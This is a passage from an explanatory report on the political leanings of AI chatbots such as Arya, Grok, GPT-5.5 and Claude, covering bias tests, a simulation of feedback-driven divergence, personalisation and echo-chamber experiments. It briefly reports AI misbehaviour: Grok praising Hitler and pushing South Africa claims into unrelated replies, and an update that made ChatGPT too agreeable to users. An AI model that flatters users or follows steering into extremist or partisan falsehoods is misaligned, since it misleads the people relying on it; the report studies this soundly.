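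Its answers were also unstable. Across 80 questions, the three responses disagreed 42.5 percent of the time, which is 34 questions. Arya sometimes scrambled the words as well, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". The disagreement sounds worse than it may be. Suppose a chatbot gives its usual answer with probability p and a single alternative the rest of the time. The chance that three responses are not all the same is then

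3p(1 − p)

For this to equal 42.5 percent, p must be about 0.83. A chatbot that gives its usual answer five times out of six would look about as inconsistent as Arya did, and the most common of its three responses would still be the usual one 93 percent of the time. Arya was less regular than this, since it occasionally gave three different answers to a question. Even so, the inconsistency probably did not determine Arya's placement on the quizzes. It matters more to an ordinary user, who asks once and cannot tell whether the answer is the usual one.

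Truth Search cited conservative sources, but it scored left of centre on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it among the "outsider left". Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests of 2024, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The other mainstream chatbots had not become noticeably more conservative, although Google's Gemini refused to answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused.

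### The Washington Post's questions

Schaul's June 2026 test for the Washington Post put 30 questions to six models and asked for short written answers. A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reproduces the Post's figures.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
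|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya, the chatbot that Gab sells to conservatives, presented only the left's side in 15 answers and only the right's side in one. By this measure, it leaned left slightly more than Claude. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives Arya's ratio as twelve to one, which does not fit the Post's percentages.

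Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but they were balanced in different ways. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer. Grok gave only one side in 22 of its 30 answers, and those split almost evenly, 12 for the left and 10 for the right. Someone who asks Grok about a single subject will therefore probably read only one side. No other model gave more than two right-only answers.

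The word limit heavily affected these results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing Schaul's conditions one by one. Its author used other language models to score the answers and checked samples by hand. The next table gives the reported share of left-only answers, starting with the Post's own result.

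| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's writing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also left out | 16% | 0% |

The models' writing instructions were to write at the level of a 14-year-old, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. The last instruction seemed to matter more than the reading level, possibly because "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error. A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30 percent of Democrats held the position scored as left-leaning or fewer than 30 percent of Republicans held the one scored as right-leaning. One such question was whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources.

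However, a model can present both sides and still make one sound better. When the author had the answers scored again for any preference, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers under the fairest conditions favoured the left at least a little, as did 30 percent of Claude's. The Post exaggerated how often these models leave out the right's arguments, but it was correct that GPT-5.5 leans left. The author did not retest Arya or Grok. Arya's share of left-only answers would probably also fall without the word limit, but that alone would not make it conservative, as Brookings found it to be.

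### Why the tests disagree about Arya

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour of military conquest, so Schaul's scoring must have put Arya's answer on the left, although most American conservatives would also oppose such a conquest. In other questions, the right-leaning position was to ban labour unions or to regard Russia as an ally. A chatbot that answered like an ordinary Republican would therefore have been marked left-only on several questions. Brookings relied on the quizzes' own scoring, which avoids a reporter's judgement but lets the quiz makers decide what counts as conservative.

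The form of the answer may also matter. Brookings asked Arya to choose its preferences from a list. A chatbot instructed to be conservative only has to pick the option a conservative would pick. Schaul asked for a piece of writing and ruled out the first person, so the model had to produce arguments without speaking as anyone in particular. It may then have used whatever arguments were most common in its training text. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Arya's replies on X in July 2025 were also free text and were clearly not left-leaning.

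Those replies came from Gab's own product, as did the answers Brookings collected, since its researchers paid for Arya and used the chat window. Schaul tested the models behind the products and supplied his own instructions. When developers connect to a model through its programming interface, their system prompt can replace the one the maker uses in its app. If Arya's conservatism comes mostly from Gab's prompt, Schaul may have tested Arya without much of it. The instructions WIRED found make this plausible. Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, which would still affect the model under a different prompt, but Gab has not published how it built the model.

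Finally, more than half a year passed between the tests. A small company can replace its chatbot's underlying model while keeping the chatbot's name, and the new model may respond differently to the same tailoring.

The difference between product and interface seems the most likely of these explanations, with the choice of questions adding to it. Someone could check by putting Schaul's questions to Arya in Gab's app and the Brookings quizzes to it through the interface. If Arya were conservative in the app and liberal through the interface, whatever the questions, Gab's prompt would be the cause. For now, the Brookings results are the better guide to what Gab's customers get, and Schaul's test suggests that a chatbot's advertised politics may be superficial.

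### How far a capable model can be pushed

Musk has complained that liberal bias in AI is "tough to remove, because there is so much woke content on the internet", the New York Times columnist Roose reported in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*. The Decoder likewise suspects that Grok leans left on many subjects because xAI trained it on the same text as its competitors, or even on their chatbots' answers. If this is right, training text limits how far developers can fit a chatbot to a community's views, at least if they want a model as capable as everyone else's.

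The political commentator Richard Hanania (2026) argues that AI companies optimise for intelligence, and that there are limits to what a system can believe while remaining intelligent. He compares models to two bright people who have the same information and want the truth. They may vote differently, but neither will conclude that Trump won the 2020 election. He says a model goes "haywire" when its owner forces such beliefs on it. His examples are Gemini, which drew black Nazis after Google told it to make its pictures more diverse, and Grok in July 2025. He accepts that a developer could make a capable model act as a partisan, but he doubts that many people would want one, because propaganda works only on those who think they are getting the truth.

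Grok's failures in 2025 are poor evidence for this argument. In May, Grok followed its instruction about South Africa so closely that it raised the subject with people who had asked about baseball. If xAI's account is correct, the same happened in July, when outdated instructions told Grok to match the tone of other people's posts and it matched the tone of extremists' posts. The model was too easy to steer, and xAI could not control the side effects. When Graham and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers, the tuning had similar side effects.

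The LessWrong post suggests a reason why pushing a model to the right might cause this kind of trouble. Companies work hard to train models away from bigotry, which often appears in internet text alongside praise for Trump and links to ordinary conservative sites. A model that learns to avoid the bigotry may also learn to avoid the conservatism, so pushing it back towards conservatism could bring back some of the bigotry. This is speculation, but it would explain why Musk's attempt to make an assistant without "woke" habits produced one that, for a few hours, praised Hitler.

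Experiments also show that political tailoring need not damage a model. Rozado (2024, quoted in Mind Matters, 2024) called fine-tuning a model towards a chosen political position "relatively straightforward". Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 towards the hard right, and its accuracy in mathematics barely changed. But a Mistral model lost nearly half its score in logic after right-wing tuning. Similar damage may explain Arya's scrambled words, though a less skilled team or a weaker model could explain them equally well.

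The later versions of Grok support the argument better. After two years of public effort by its owner to change it, Grok 4.3 still gave slightly more left-only than right-only answers in Schaul's test. Hanania also cites a preprint by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues, who collected about 1.67 million requests on X for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim between February and September 2025, a period that includes all three of the interventions described above. Overall, the two services were more likely to judge Republicans' posts untrue than Democrats'. Users chose which posts to check, so this does not measure Grok's lean, but Musk's changes did not make the fact-checks favour his own side.

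xAI, on the other hand, has clearly moved Grok to the right. The New York Times asked the May and July 2025 versions the same political questions and found that more than half of the answers had shifted to the right, especially on government and the economy. In Schaul's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments five times as often as the next model, DeepSeek. On trans rights it took only the right's side, which matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that subject. In Timoneda's audit, Grok 4.3 also contradicted the evidence on climate change when answering some of the sceptics. A model can therefore compete with the leading assistants and still get facts wrong in a partisan direction.

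It is also uncertain whether xAI tried to push Grok any further. Musk promotes it as a truth-seeker and has shared research that places it closer to the centre than its rivals. If xAI was aiming for the centre, an almost even split between left and right may be a success, and it cannot show how far Grok could be pushed.

The evidence fits a weaker claim than Hanania's. The training text determines a model's initial politics, and its maker can then change its answers fairly easily on a few chosen subjects. Changing them on every subject at once, without unwanted effects elsewhere, is much harder. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling a chatbot's many subtle answers is "a leading-edge technical problem". A small group can probably get a chatbot that defends its position on abortion or trans rights. On subjects nobody thought to test, though,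 it may find, as Truth Social did, that the chatbot's answers still reflect the underlying model's original politics.

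## Whether users sort by politics and drive models apart

Gab and xAI set out to make chatbots that differ from the default assistants, but chatbots could also drift apart without anyone intending it. The Manhattan Institute has warned that people might seek out AIs that reinforce their beliefs. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) add that users' choices can then change the models.

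Suppose two assistants start out almost alike, but one is slightly more sympathetic to gun control. A few more Democrats than Republicans choose it. Its users rate the answers they agree with more highly, the company trains on those ratings, and the next version is more sympathetic still. Some Republicans notice and leave, so the next batch of ratings is even more one-sided. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

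The loop depends on three conditions. First, people's politics must influence which model they choose (political sorting). Second, training on one audience's feedback must change a model lastingly, and beyond the questions its users rated. Third, users must notice the resulting differences and choose models based on them. Törnberg and colleagues have experimental evidence on sorting and training, but none on whether users react to the differences such training produces.

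### Choosing a model by its politics

In a companion experiment led by Michael Heseltine, a sociologist at Oxford, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to help them in a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the paid one. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice.

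The gap widened when participants' pay depended on picking an accurate system, even though this gave them a reason to set politics aside. Perhaps they believed that the system closer to their politics was more accurate. They had also seen more of the systems by then, so the payment may not have caused the change.

A gap of 19.9 points is far from complete separation. If there were only two models and the parties' preferences mirrored each other, a gap of that size would mean that about 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans chose the more left-leaning one.

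For their simulation, Törnberg and colleagues needed to turn these gaps into a sensitivity, α, which measures how strongly political fit affects a choice. They place users and models on a scale from -1 (left) to 1 (right). Let 2d be how much farther a user is from the less congenial of two models than from the other. The user then picks the congenial model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2αd))

and the gap between two mirrored groups of users, g, is tanh(αd). Solving for the sensitivity gives

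α = atanh(g) / d

For the smaller gap, g is 0.103 and atanh(g) is about 0.1034. If the difference participants perceived between the models, d, was 0.10, α is about 1.03. If d was 0.05, α is 2.07. For the larger gap, α is 2.02 or 4.03, respectively. Törnberg and colleagues chose both values of d as plausible benchmarks, because nobody measured how far apart participants thought the models were. The same gap could therefore come from people caring a little about a large difference or a lot about a small one.

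Brand names probably account for some of the sorting. The repeat-choice estimates imply that about 77 percent of participants returned to an earlier favourite when they saw the names, and about 65 percent when they did not. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when participants knew Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

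A brand can also get a political reputation for reasons unrelated to its answers. Anthropic angered the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Axios, 2026). Some Democrats may prefer Claude for that reason alone, which would give the company a more Democratic audience and, if it trains on ratings, more feedback from Democrats.

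### Who uses which chatbot

The general public shows less sign of sorting. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used chatbots. *The Politics of AI* reports that Democrats used AI more frequently in early 2026, at 30.1 percent against 25 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for education.

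These figures cover chatbots in general, but the loop depends on which ones people pick. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and 24 percent use Gemini, compared with 8 percent for Grok and 6 percent for Claude. The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that chatbots ranked in the same order across political groups. Grok and Claude, which divided the parties in the experiment, therefore have small audiences, while ChatGPT draws users from both parties. As long as that lasts, ChatGPT's feedback will be politically mixed even if OpenAI does nothing to balance it.

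People who work in politics seem to sort more by party. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes a survey of 68 American campaign professionals in which Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans. The sample is small, and consultants may copy their colleagues. But Renault and colleagues found a similar split among ordinary users of X. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

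Sorting among politically active people could have an effect out of proportion to their numbers. Only 13 percent of American adults get news from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. People who use a chatbot only to write spreadsheets give its maker no feedback on its answers about gun control, so a model's political feedback comes mostly from the minority who ask about politics. If that minority sorts by politics, each model's political feedback will lean one way, even when its user base as a whole is balanced.

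Users also sort by income. A survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that 80 percent of Claude's weekly US users live in households earning more than $100,000 a year, compared with 37 percent of Meta AI's (The Decoder, *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier*). Richer and poorer users may rate answers about rent control or inheritance tax differently. Models could then come to give different answers on those subjects, even if nobody chose a chatbot for its politics.

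### Training on one side's feedback

To find out what one-sided feedback does to a model, Törnberg and colleagues trained paired copies of the same model on opposite audiences. They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method PoliTune also used, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example contains a question, x, a preferred answer, y_w, and a rejected answer, y_l. Training adjusts the model to reduce

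L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the original model, which stays frozen. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. E is the average over all training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant β, which Törnberg and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and larger values hold it closer.

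Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss L is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The formula does not take into account whether the preferred answer is true, so if most of an audience prefers a false statement, the method makes the model more likely to produce it.

The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with the answers that Democrats and Republicans gave. The researchers trained the model on the 500 available questions on which the parties differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each of which had to select one of the survey's options. The researchers then simulated 50 users per question. For one copy of the model, 90 percent were Democrats and 10 percent were Republicans. For the other, the shares were reversed.

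Each simulated user preferred the answer that was most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one. If 70 percent of real Democrats wanted stricter gun laws, for example, every simulated Democrat would prefer the answer supporting them, and the views of the other 30 percent would disappear. The feedback was therefore more partisan than the 90/10 split alone would have made it. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of today's market.

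They tested each pair on 160 questions that neither copy had seen in training, again chosen for large differences between the parties. The prompts did not mention the user's politics. The stronger training made two passes through the data instead of one, with a learning rate three times as high. Its results are averages of five complete runs.

| Model | Questions answered differently, stronger training | Questions answered differently, lighter training |
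|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

With lighter training, the copies disagreed on only five or six of the 160 questions. A company that makes small updates and checks each one could therefore see very little divergence each time, though it might add up over many updates.

The stronger training produced many differences, but not all of them were political. Some may be random, since the researchers did not train any pair on identical feedback for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence of a political effect. The researchers scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. In all five runs of every model family, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience had the higher average score. If the direction were random, this would happen in a given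 family about 3 percent of the time.

The average political difference was small, however. The figures carried over into the simulation imply that the copies' scores differed by roughly 2 to 4.5 percentage points after the stronger training. Two copies can give different answers to two-fifths of the questions and still be fairly close politically, because many of the changes cancel out or involve options that both parties like about equally. With another prompt format, the copies still disagreed, but GPT-OSS's disagreements followed party lines less clearly.

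Feedback on one subject can change a model's answers on others. The researchers divided the questions into foreign policy, government and media, economics and welfare, and culture and immigration, then left one area out of training at a time and tested the models only on that area. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8 percent of the questions, or 33.7 percent with the second prompt format, and kept about two-thirds or more of the political gap. Mistral showed a consistent political effect mainly on economics and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied. Foreign policy had only eight usable test questions, so the results for that area are weak evidence.

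Graham and colleagues had found that economics answers could also shift a model on other subjects, but those answers were full arguments written to favour one side. Törnberg and colleagues used short answers and varied only who preferred which answer, and this still shifted Qwen on subjects nobody had rated. One-sided feedback about taxes could therefore shift a company's model on abortion and guns, even if the company balanced its users' feedback on those two subjects.

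Providers disclose little about which users' ratings they train on or how much weight these get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the learning step happens in commercial assistants on a scale that matters. OpenAI evidently trained on its users' ratings to some extent. After an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, the company withdrew it and said it would rely less on short-term feedback in future tuning, according to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. This suggests that user feedback can shift a major assistant and that a company can notice and reverse the change.

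### Adapting to each user instead

A company could also keep a politically mixed audience by giving each user answers that suit their politics. Törnberg and colleagues tried this in an exploratory experiment, with one training run per model. They trained on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican preferences and stated the user's party in every example. They then asked the models the same questions as a Democrat and as a Republican.

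Mistral gave the two users different answers on about 19 to 24 percent of unseen questions, but Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 percent. GPT-OSS's results varied with the prompt format. In the earlier experiment, Qwen's copies had drifted apart most and Mistral's least. Adapting to individual users may reduce how much a model shifts as a whole, but three models and single runs are too little evidence to establish that.

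Some evidence now comes from ordinary accounts. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each participant asked the same election questions from their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated every answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). The judges were not told which answers ChatGPT had personalised.

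With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers also estimated a closely related effect, the extra difference that memory made to an answer's slant in either direction, which was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and their tone and sources did not differ substantially. The analysis is preliminary, and the figures may change.

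Timoneda's audit found a much larger shift in GPT-5.5's answers on abortion, but its scripted users had just stated their views on abortion. Most real chat histories probably contain much weaker hints about users' views, so the Princeton figure is the better guide to everyday use.

Personalisation of this kind would weaken the loop, because a Republican who gets agreeable answers from ChatGPT has less reason to switch to Grok. Republicans and Democrats would still get different information, though. People might also choose a model they find agreeable and then get answers tailored to them within it.

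### Whether users would notice

No experiment has yet tested whether people choose between models because of differences like those that feedback produced. Törnberg and colleagues suggest offering people the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without labels to see whether they sort by politics, which would start the loop again.

People can notice political differences between models when the differences are large enough. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals approved of most models' default answers more than conservatives did, with Grok as the exception. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), most participants could tell a left-leaning fact-checking bot from a right-leaning one. But a bot designed to lean left or right is easier to recognise than a model whose answers have shifted by a few points.

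Some large political differences between models never reach ordinary users. In October 2026 the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name the candidate to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told the models not to evade the question. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT chose the Democrat in about 97 percent of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in about 92 percent. Each model also refused hundreds of times. Convovo used the developers' interface with web search switched on, but the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question.

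When the team turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in only 43. Neither model's choice of candidate is therefore fixed, and a user would have trouble learning from a few conversations which way a model leans.

It's also unclear whether users want a model to move toward their views. Free Systems describes research in which people in both parties liked neutral answers most, but the same post cites other work in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views. If most people prefer neutral answers, a company whose model drifted toward one side would lose users in the middle and perhaps some on that side, giving it a commercial reason to correct the drift.

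### When small differences grow

To explore what would happen if all the conditions held at once, Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Half the users cluster around -0.4 on the political scale and half around 0.4, and their views never change. The models start close to 0, with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user scores every model by

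U = −α|x − z| + ρ

where x is the user's position and z the model's. The bonus ρ, for habit, applies only to the model the user chose last time, and the main simulation sets it to zero. The higher a model's score, the more likely the user is to choose it. Each model then moves according to its users' feedback:

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

In this equation, f is the average feedback from the model's current users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly regularisation pulls the model back to the neutral centre. The main simulation uses η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

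Suppose one model sits at 0.05, slightly right of centre, and its rival sits at -0.05. If α is 4, about 60 percent of right-leaning users and 40 percent of left-leaning users choose the first model. Its audience then averages about 0.08, which is further right than the model, so the model moves to 0.051 and the gap between the two models grows with each round. If α is 2, the split is closer to 55 and 45 percent and the audience averages only 0.04, so the model moves back to 0.049 and the gap eventually disappears.

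In general, for models near the centre, the audience's average position is about 0.4 × α × z. Differences therefore grow when

η(0.4α − 1) > λ

With the main simulation's values, the tipping point is an α of about 3. Only the highest of the four sensitivities calculated from the human experiment (1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03) exceeds it. Getting 4.03 requires both the larger choice gap and the assumption that participants were reacting to a very small political difference.

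The main simulation uses an α of 4, which Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge is near the top of their range. The models and their audiences moved apart together. The models' starting positions almost completely determined their final ones (correlation 0.974), so a model that began slightly left of the others by chance usually stayed there. When the researchers reassigned users' feedback to random models without changing which models users chose, most of the divergence disappeared. Sorting therefore drives the simulated models apart only when they also learn from their own audiences.

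Habit makes the loop easier to start, because a model keeps the partisan users it has already attracted. If users return as often as they did in the experiment, the tipping point falls to roughly 2, close to two of the other estimates. But some participants probably returned because they liked a model's politics, and also counting those returns as habit would exaggerate the effect. Stronger regularisation makes the loop harder to start. Raising λ to 0.05 moves the tipping point to about 5, above all four estimates.

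The simulation leaves out most of the reasons people choose software, including price, quality and which assistant came with their phone. It also gives models a single political dimension, although in the training experiments models shifted on some subjects and not others. It supports the claim that divergence could sustain itself if users were quite sensitive to politics and companies trained heavily on their own users' feedback. The surveys suggest that the American public as a whole is not nearly that sensitive, though some politically active users may be closer.

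### Mixing the feedback

If the loop did start, a company could interrupt it by training on feedback from a broader population. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by gradually replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from simulated users who represented the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Unseen questions on which the copies disagreed |
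|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The remaining 3.8 percent is roughly the disagreement due to chance, since both copies were then learning from the same population. Sharing even a quarter of the feedback removed about a third of the disagreement, so a company could reduce it without entirely giving up its own users' ratings.

Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of about five points can arise by chance. In a companion test, increasing the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50 raised disagreement from 20.6 to 26.9 to 32.9 percent. The 20-user run gave 26.9 percent, while the unpooled run in the table gave 31.9 percent with essentially the same settings. Chance might therefore explain the rise from 20 to 50 users, but the fall to 3.8 percent is much too large for that.

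Pooling stops models from moving apart, but it doesn't make them neutral. Two copies trained on the same slanted pool would acquire the same slant, and someone has to decide whose preferences the pool should reflect. One company also can't pool ratings for the whole market. OpenAI can balance the ratings ChatGPT receives, but it can't bring more Democrats to Grok. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common tests and independent audits, which would not require rivals to exchange raw user data. They expect voluntary cooperation to be difficult because companies want to protect their data and please their existing users.

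The 90/10 split is less extreme than it looks for community chatbots, because Gab's customers or a traditionalist parish may well be more one-sided than that before any sorting happens. Their chatbots are still safe from this kind of drift if the makers only add a system prompt or a library to somebody else's model, because ratings then don't change the model's parameters. If a maker does train on its members' ratings, pooling them with the general public's would dilute the viewpoint that members came for. Using them alone could push the chatbot further toward that viewpoint than most members want, especially if the most committed members rate the most answers. The maker could instead weight the ratings so that each part of the community counts in proportion to its size.

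## Whether a like-minded chatbot hardens beliefs

In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, users change their models without being influenced by them. Petri objected to partisan chatbots because of that influence, arguing that people who hear their own beliefs repeated are less likely to find out when they are wrong.

People who discuss this worry often treat three different effects as one. A chatbot persuades an opponent when it moves someone towards a view they rejected. It reinforces a supporter when it makes someone more certain of a view they already held, moves them to a more extreme version of it, or makes them harder to correct. It can also change how people feel about the other side, whatever they think about policy.

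Suppose a Catholic who opposes the death penalty uses her parish's chatbot for a year. She already agrees with its answers on the subject, so she doesn't need persuading. Her belief has hardened if she now dismisses research on deterrence that she would once have read. She may also have come to despise people who support executions, but she could do that without becoming any surer of her own view.

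A chatbot can entrench beliefs only by reinforcing what its users already think. Evidence that chatbots are persuasive doesn't show that they do this, because in most persuasion experiments the chatbot argues against the participant's views. If anything, a chatbot that persuades people in these experiments weakens their existing beliefs.

### Fact-checks from a partisan chatbot

One sign of a hardened belief is that its holder rejects corrections from the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 American adults. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 that searched the web during the conversation. The left-leaning one drew on outlets such as the Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. They also used a system prompt to instruct each chatbot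 to express its side's principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and, where possible, cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes.

Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half were false, and the set was balanced between the parties. Participants then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot after seeing examples of its sources and used it for all eight headlines.

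| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, using both chatbots | Change in trust, using a chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in headlines in the right direction even when the chatbot and the participant were on opposite political sides. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, which gained less trust if the participant saw the chatbot as distant too. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no detectable difference. Partisans evidently accept facts from the other side's chatbot, at least about individual news stories.

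Users also accepted the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. But the left-leaning chatbot judged 88 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. Access to professional fact-checkers probably helped both, and a community chatbot that excluded such sources might do much worse. If its errors also favoured its own side, its users would accumulate false beliefs favouring that side.

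When people could choose, 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates took the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Most liberals and conservatives picked their own side's sources, as some people do when choosing between commercial chatbots. Participants' trust in false headlines still fell about as much as in the first experiment. Choosing a like-minded chatbot did not keep people from being corrected, because the chatbot was usually accurate.

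He, Horne and Nevo measured trust straight after each conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a fact-check. People may also change their minds about a headline more easily than about a belief they have held for years.

### What people ask a chatbot that agrees with them

A chatbot could also harden beliefs by influencing what people look for. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early test of this with GPT-4. They asked 223 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Each participant asked a chatbot at least three questions and then wrote a short essay.

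The like-minded chatbot retrieved only documents that were neutral or supported the participant's existing view, and its prompt told it to favour that view. The opposing chatbot did the reverse, and a third drew on documents from all sides. The researchers measured how one-sided a person's questions were with

(questions favouring their own view − questions favouring the other view) / all questions

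They scored the sentences of the essays in the same way.

| Measure | Like-minded chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards own view, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The like-minded chatbot had a large effect on the questions people asked and a small effect on their attitudes. With about 75 people in each group, the difference in attitudes between the like-minded and neutral groups fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the effect on questions may come from what the chatbot says first. If it starts by arguing for sanctuary cities and the user asks to hear more, that question counts as one-sided, though the user may only be curious.

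The next part of the experiment gives better evidence of reinforcement. Participants read two new articles, one on each side, and rated how far they agreed with them. Everyone preferred the article on their own side, but the gap between the ratings averaged 2.44 points after the like-minded chatbot and 1.84 after the neutral one. A single short session with a like-minded chatbot therefore made people somewhat more partisan in judging articles it had not shown them.

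Participants recognised that the opposing chatbot was against their views, but they did not rate the like-minded one as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Even people who know a chatbot's stance from its name may underestimate how much its answers influence what they ask next.

Giving people an opposing chatbot does not seem to be an easy remedy, since it made their essays more balanced but barely changed their questions or attitudes. The problem also occurs with neutral chatbots. In a separate comparison with 115 people, Sharma and colleagues found that about 15 percent of questions to a neutral chatbot were one-sided, compared with 1.5 percent of ordinary web searches. People put more of their opinions into sentences than into keywords.

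### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

These experiments last minutes, so they cannot show how chatbots affect public debate. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examines that question using 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. Its main finding is that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made comments more ideological but less hostile.

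The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. "Gun violence", for example, is more common among Democrats and "illegal immigrants" among Republicans. They then compared the change around the release date with the change around the same date a year earlier:

effect = (A₂₀₂₂ − B₂₀₂₂) − (A₂₀₂₁ − B₂₀₂₁)

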